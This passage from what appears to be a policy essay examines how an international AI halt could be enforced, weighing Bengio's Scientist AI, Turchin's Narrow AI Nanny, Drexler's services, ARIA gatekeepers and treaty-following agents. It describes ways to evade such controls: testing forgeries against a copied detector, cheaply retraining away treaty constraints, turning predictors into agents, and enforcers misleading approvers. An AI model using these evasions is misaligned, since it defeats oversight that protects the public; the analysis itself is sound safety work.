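These growth rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post thought 16 to 26 was reasonable for how quickly the cost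 of a given test score falls, but too high for catch-up progress itself.

A hidden project trying to build the first system of its kind couldn't copy a stronger model's outputs or reuse a method that had already worked, so the higher rates probably exaggerate how fast it would advance. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would reduce a hundredfold safety margin to about fourteenfold, and the other parties might not know if the project kept it secret.

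The size at which a cluster must be reported would also have to fall. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a single H100 could do the work that takes 16 today after about two and a half years. If it grew sixteenfold every year, that would take one year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

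### How far a research ban would help

The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips. It covers work on cheaper ways to train general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would continue. To check compliance, the parties would interview researchers, track who employs them, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

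Even a partly effective ban could delay progress by a useful amount. If efficiency went from tripling every year to tripling every two years, the hundredfold improvement would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. If it tripled only every ten years, the improvement would take 42 years. Starting from 16-fold growth a year, the same proportional slowdowns would give 3.3 and 17 years.

Chip limits might themselves slow research. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, a hidden project with 10,000 chips would have to choose between using them for experiments and for training. But Epoch AI also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms. The MIRI agreement's rules on training methods cover data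 selection and generation, but an inspector might struggle to tell forbidden data work from cleaning medical texts for a permitted system.

AI that can do research weakens the case for relying on a ban. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could become extremely powerful without more hardware if better software produces better AI researchers, who then improve the software faster still. Inspectors who counted every chip correctly could still miss the danger, so they would have to monitor what existing models were working on, which is much harder than checking for large training runs. Scher and colleagues could set this problem aside in 2025 because existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance the field much. The problem is harder to set aside after METR's more recent finding that Anthropic's models were improving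 nearly twice as fast with AI help.

### How long hardware enforcement could last

At monitored sites, hardware enforcement could replace a highly capable enforcer for as long as states let inspectors in and the AI systems still allowed couldn't defeat the checks. At hidden sites, it would work only until research reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous system to below what inspectors can detect. If such a system would take a million chips today and inspectors can find every site with more than 10,000, the parties have between one and four years without a research ban. A ban that halved the pace of progress would give them about two to eight years, and one that stopped nine-tenths of progress would give them 11 to 42.

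For a ten-year halt with the same margin, efficiency could grow by no more than about 1.6 times a year, roughly half the pace that the lowest estimate implies. Growth might stay under that limit if most researchers obeyed the ban. This would be much less likely if a state ran a secret programme that used AI systems as researchers, since inspectors couldn't interview them or notice them changing jobs.

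These estimates also assume that permitted AI doesn't become much more capable. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design checks today that would work against superintelligence, which might break the codes that protect the chips or make advanced chips outside the monitored factories. Hardware enforcement therefore works best if it starts early, while a dangerous system still needs a building that a satellite can recognise. Once the hardware for such a system fits in a shipping container, the parties will need informants or a much better way of searching.

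## Enforcement by specialised AI systems

Once a dangerous system fits in a shipping container, any better way to find it will probably rely on AI. The parties would want that AI to be capable enough to find the container but too limited to threaten anyone. Several researchers have proposed roughly this kind of system, and they disagree mainly about what a designer should leave out.

### Four limits on an enforcer

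A designer can limit an enforcer's skills, for example by training it only to read satellite images. If its agency is limited, it can answer questions but has no goals of its own and cannot act on its answers. If its authority is limited, its conclusions have no effect until people approve them. The designer can also limit its resources, including the chips, money, network connections and machines it can use.

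Each limit leaves some danger. An enforcer that can only recognise data centres might still have the authority to cut their power, and could cut power to the wrong building by mistake. A dictator could use an enforcer that only answers questions. An enforcer that needs approval for every step could mislead the people who approve its actions, and one confined to a single computer could still find a flaw in the software that runs power stations if asked.

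*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also suggests restricting how far ahead a system can plan. An enforcer that plans only an hour ahead couldn't spend ten years preparing a coup, but it also couldn't run an investigation that lasts weeks.

The chapter "Engineering the future" in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* sorts AI by autonomy, generality and capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is capable but narrow. Aguirre thinks systems with only one of these features cause the fewest problems. Systems with two are more useful but take a major effort to manage, and he would forbid systems with all three. An enforcer that matched the strongest violator in general capability and acted autonomously would have all three.

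### Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) relies on limiting the enforcer's skills. Turchin assumes nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could lead to one, must not exist. But he also thinks only powerful AI could monitor the world closely enough to stop people from building AGI, which must therefore "exist and non-exist simultaneously".

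He considers three ways around this contradiction. The AI could be an aid to human thinking, with no agency of its own. It could be a copy of a human mind instead of something artificial. Or it could lack general intelligence and get its strength from data and other resources, the option he develops.

In Turchin's plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other country. It then sets up an "AI Police" to monitor any laboratory or researcher who might build a forbidden system. Turchin thinks this is most likely to start in the US National Security Agency or the Chinese government, since a state can combine AI with secret data, almost unlimited money and nuclear weapons. He thinks the advantage might last no more than a year, so its owner would have to use it quickly.

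Turchin acknowledges that the first step amounts to conquering the world. He warns that it could start a world war and calls it potentially immoral. He describes the plan as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but doesn't recommend it, and would prefer countries to set up a committee at the United Nations.

A system with narrow skills can give its owner enormous power. Suppose a country keeps five missile submarines at sea so that it can retaliate after any attack, and a rival trains an AI that can do nothing except find submarines in ocean data. If the AI locates each submarine half the time, it has about a 3 per cent chance of locating all five at once, and the country is fairly safe. If it locates each one 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 59 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to 95 per cent. The rival could then sink them all before making its demands, provided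 it could also deal with any missiles on land. Limiting the system's skills makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but doesn't restrain the government that owns it.

That government would also be hard to police. Turchin worries that his AI Police could have a blind spot at its centre, as centralised systems often do. If the superpower running the AI Police owned the hidden data centre, the alarm would go to the same officials who were hiding it.

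Turchin wrote in 2018 that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, which would leave time for a narrow system to take control. This part of the plan is now less plausible, because general-purpose models have since improved very quickly and the strongest known ones belong to companies. Intelligence agencies may have secret systems, but their old lead in codebreaking doesn't show that they lead in AI.

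### Intelligence without agency

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would limit an AI's agency rather than its skills. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat an agent as something with intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have general intelligence but no goals or means to act. Its only function would be to answer questions with probabilities.

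An ordinary language model learns to imitate people's writing, and Bengio fears that it also picks up human drives such as self-preservation. The Scientist AI's training data would instead label most documents as claims that somebody made, and the system would look for the facts that best explain why people made those claims. For instance, if a ministry's records list 10,000 machine tools delivered to a factory, the tools may have arrived, or the ministry may have bought AI chips and lied. The system would weigh both explanations against everything else it knew, which would be useful to an enforcer whose opponent forges purchase records.

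An honest predictor would often report a low probability rather than raise an alarm. Suppose one large factory in 1,000 hides a data centre, and a certain heat pattern appears at 90 per cent of the factories that hide one and at 2 per cent of those that don't. The predictor would then report about a 4 per cent chance that a factory with the pattern hides a data centre. Inspectors would have to visit about 23 such factories for every data centre they found.

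Under Bengio's design, trainers also must not reward the system for what happens after it answers. A detector that was rewarded whenever governments acted on its warnings could learn to write alarming ones. The Scientist AI would learn only from how well it explained a fixed set of past data.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. They consider harms that would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Their bound is

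chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with the same training error. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for why both numbers should be small is that training gives no direct reward for causing harm. But the limit on C is an assumption of the theorem, and nobody has yet built a full system in which to measure C.

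The argument covers dangers that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out misuse of an honest predictor, questions designed to trick it, and doctored training data. A state with a hidden data centre could attempt all three. It might plant false documents where the predictor's trainers would collect them. If it had access to the predictor, it could ask which of ten sites inspectors were least likely to find, and an honest answer would help the state hide its data centre.

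Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio has nevertheless become more hopeful. He had felt "desperate" three years earlier but now sees a way forward through his work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop the Scientist AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, he said LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropists and hoped for much more from governments. LawZero could begin by retraining an existing model to be more honest, but the mathematical guarantees require training a new one from scratch.

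### At least as smart as the agent it monitors

Bengio wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks those that are too risky. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that he emphasised that an effective safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He therefore accepts that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it polices, and tries to make such a guardrail safe by removing its agency.

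He qualified this in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said a small monitor could miss a loophole that a smarter agent finds, but a guardrail needs less computing power and a smaller training run than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. It would still have to be very good at that task.

The guardrail also works much better if the same people train both it and the agent, because they can then keep the agent from learning to exploit cases where the guardrail is unsure. Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and a hostile system can always find a way past it. An AI enforcer would face such a contest, since the violator trains its own AI.

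A violator's chance of fooling the enforcer's detector depends on how often it can practise. Suppose a forged set of records has a 1 per cent chance of passing. A violator that gets one attempt will almost certainly fail. But if it has a copy of the detector and can test 100 forgeries in private, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain to. The parties should therefore keep the detector away from anyone it might be used to investigate. But every party is a possible suspect, and none will want to be accused on the evidence of a detector it can't examine. They could let one another's auditors test it in a guarded building, with a limit on the number of tests.

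A guardrail also needs the cooperation of whoever operates the agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. Before the patch is released, the system around the agent compares the predicted benefits, harms and uncertainty with preset thresholds. Inspectors could insist on such a check at a declared data centre, but nobody would install it at the hidden one, where the Scientist AI could help only by assessing evidence from outside.

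Removing agency is also easier to undo than removing skill. Someone could turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. Bengio plans to build an agent in roughly this way, with the same predictor checking each action for harm, but someone who stole the predictor could leave out the check. If the parties trained a predictor to match a forbidden system, they would have to guard it almost as closely as the forbidden system itself.

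Bengio does not think prediction will always be enough. The 2025 paper suggests that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one, because treaties can reduce the risk of such a system but not eliminate it.

### Many small services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any one of them having broad goals.

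To find the hidden data centre, one service might search satellite images for cooling equipment, another might match chip deliveries against factory records, and a third might translate intercepted messages. Aguirre similarly suggests combining limited parts into a capable whole that people can monitor and understand.

Dividing the work among specialised systems could make a clever cover-up harder to notice. Suppose a site's heat output looks normal for a steelworks and its purchase records look normal for a bakery. The system that checks the heat and the one that checks the records might each find nothing odd, and a violator with good AI will choose a subtler mismatch than this. The parties would need people or a more general system to compare the results. If they gave that general system a goal and let it direct the others, they would have built the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to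 avoid.

An integrated agent may also be faster, because it doesn't have to wait for people to connect the services. Rivals in a race might accept the danger for that speed. Parties to a halt would have less reason to, though they might still feel pressure to accept it if a training run were ten days from finishing.

### Gatekeepers that demand a proof

Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, aims to build gatekeepers that let an AI act only when there is evidence, close to a mathematical proof, that the action is safe. A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, an exact definition of safety, and a proof that the proposed action meets that definition, perhaps allowing a small chance of failure. A much more capable AI could write the proof, since a simple program can check it.

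Bengio doubts that this can work where people are involved, because it needs a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and nobody can write one for most of what happens in a society. The Scientist AI would instead estimate the chance of harm as described in ordinary language, and would tend to refuse if the meaning of "harm" was unclear.

An enforcer's authority is easier to define exactly. The parties could require a proof that its software sends a shutdown command only to chips on a published list, and only after three of five named governments have signed it. Aguirre thinks engineers can already prove such properties, such as the ability to switch a system off, for quite short programs. The proof could make it much harder for a mistaken or disloyal enforcer to exceed its mandate through software, but it wouldn't help to find the hidden data centre or stop someone from stealing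 three governments' signing keys.

### Whether a weak system could stop anyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, would expect all these limits to fail, either by leaving the AI too weak to enforce anything or by leaving it powerful enough to be dangerous. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) considers whether an AI could prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI while being safe simply because it was weak. He argues that no such "pivotal weak act" exists, because stopping the whole world takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power isn't weak. His example of a strong enough act is destroying all the world's GPUs. He excludes anything people could do without AI, because they would have no reason to wait for AI to do it.

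Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a safety method, replied that no single act has to be decisive. AI that people can trust could help with safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take opportunities that a hostile system would need to grow. He also objected to the idea that a laboratory should gain overwhelming power and use it only to restrict computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. This is also a good objection to Turchin's first step.

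Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had criticised plans for such acts two months before Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that if a laboratory intends to force everyone else to stop, other people have reason to distrust it and race against it. He preferred a process in which many institutions help bring about the same result.

In the example of the hidden data centre, much of the power Yudkowsky has in mind already exists outside the AI. The other parties have inspectors, sanctions, saboteurs and aircraft, and may lack only the data centre's location. A weak AI system that only read satellite images could find it, and the parties could then stop the project. But the system would depend on governments being willing to act, and finding one site wouldn't stop anyone from building another.

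The disagreement is largely about politics. Yudkowsky's claim is most convincing when one laboratory has to stop an unwilling world by itself. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he later co-wrote, relies on states for enforcement. This is consistent with his earlier claim, because the AI no longer has to supply the power. But if better training methods let a violator succeed with only 100 chips in a container, reading satellite images won't be enough to detect it. The detector would then have to be much more capable, so its limited capability would no longer make it safe.

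### AI systems that keep the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, proposes building treaty compliance into each state's own AI agents. An agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. Governments could then commit to how their agents will behave without letting rivals monitor everything those agents do, which might reveal military secrets.

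The agents would have to interpret the treaty. They could apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle doubtful cases. Under the proposal, a state would also be legally responsible for what its agents do, so the hidden project's owner could not use the excuse that its AI had started the training run unasked.

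If the state's permitted AI refused to help conceal the hidden project, officials would have to do it themselves, and more people would learn the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it during the project. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent with 20 people and about 87 per cent with 200.

But the state could retrain a copy to remove the constraint, and this might take little compute. If training the permitted model took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and removing the treaty constraint took a thousandth as much, 16 H100s could remove it in under two days. MIRI's draft agreement doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster that small. The state could also train a new system without the constraint, and the forbidden system would presumably lack it.

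A state needs only one unconstrained copy of an agent on hidden chips to cover up a violation, even if thousands of its other agents obey the treaty. Constraining agents to follow the treaty is more useful when a company breaks the limit without its government's knowledge, or when a government wants to comply but can't supervise all its agents. However, *Treaty-Following AI* focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later.

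### Dividing the work

An agreement could combine these limits by having AI systems detect and assess while people decide and act. In Bengio's similar design, the predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate software decides what to do with them, using criteria that people have written in advance and can audit.

Enforcement software can refer uncertain cases to people. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests how a guardrail could use a range of probabilities to choose between going ahead, abstaining and deferring. Similarly, an enforcer that put the chance that a factory hides a data centre between 1 and 3 per cent could leave the factory alone. If the range ran from 5 to 70 per cent, it would pass the case to officials, who could send an inspector. Officials should choose the thresholds, rather than the software's designers, because officials have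 to decide how many innocent factories to disturb.

The table applies this division to the five steps of enforcement before the forbidden system is finished.

| Step | What AI could do | What people would do | High general capability needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Search drafts for loopholes | Negotiate, and settle unclear cases | No |
| Detection | Search for hidden sites | Inspect the likeliest ones | Yes, if the violator hides well |
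| Attribution | Compare explanations of the evidence | Question witnesses and demand records | Helpful, but access matters more |
| Judgement | Estimate probabilities | Decide whether there was a breach and how grave it was | No |
| Response | Run narrow tools that people control | Choose, authorise and carry out the action | No |

Detecting violations requires general capability because the violator chooses the hiding place. A detector trained only to recognise cooling towers would miss chips that a state had hidden in a flooded mine. To identify the mine as a possible site, the detector may need knowledge of geology, electricity, bribery and many other subjects.

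Attribution can draw on the same kind of knowledge, but investigators usually have a site to start from and can look for the people who worked there. Judgement depends more on whether the parties trust the people deciding than on how clever those people are. Responding by sabotage requires skill at only one task. This changes if the forbidden system is finished and starts defending itself. Cutting the power might still work then, but trying to out-hack the system probably wouldn't.

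Two detectors would be better than one if different parties built them. Suppose an American and a Chinese detector each find 80 per cent of hidden sites and wrongly flag 2 per cent of innocent ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If inspectors visit every site that either detector flags, they reach 96 per cent of the hidden sites, along with about 400 of every 10,000 innocent ones. If they visit only those that both flag, they reach 64 per cent of the hidden sites and about four of every 10,000 innocent ones. An alarm from either could justify an inspection, but using force should require much stronger evidence. Requiring both to agree would let a guilty state protect itself by building a detector that ignored its own sites. In practice the detectors would share some blind spots, since their makers would probably train them on much of the same data.

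The parties could place strict limits on a highly capable detector by running it in a sealed building on copies of satellite images and trade records, with no outside connection and no power to give orders. It would produce a list of suspicious places, with a probability and the evidence for each. Inspectors could check every place on the list, so a false accusation would usually come to light. Omissions are much harder to notice, whether they result from a mistake or from someone training the detector to leave a place out, and the parties could test for them only by hiding some chips themselves.
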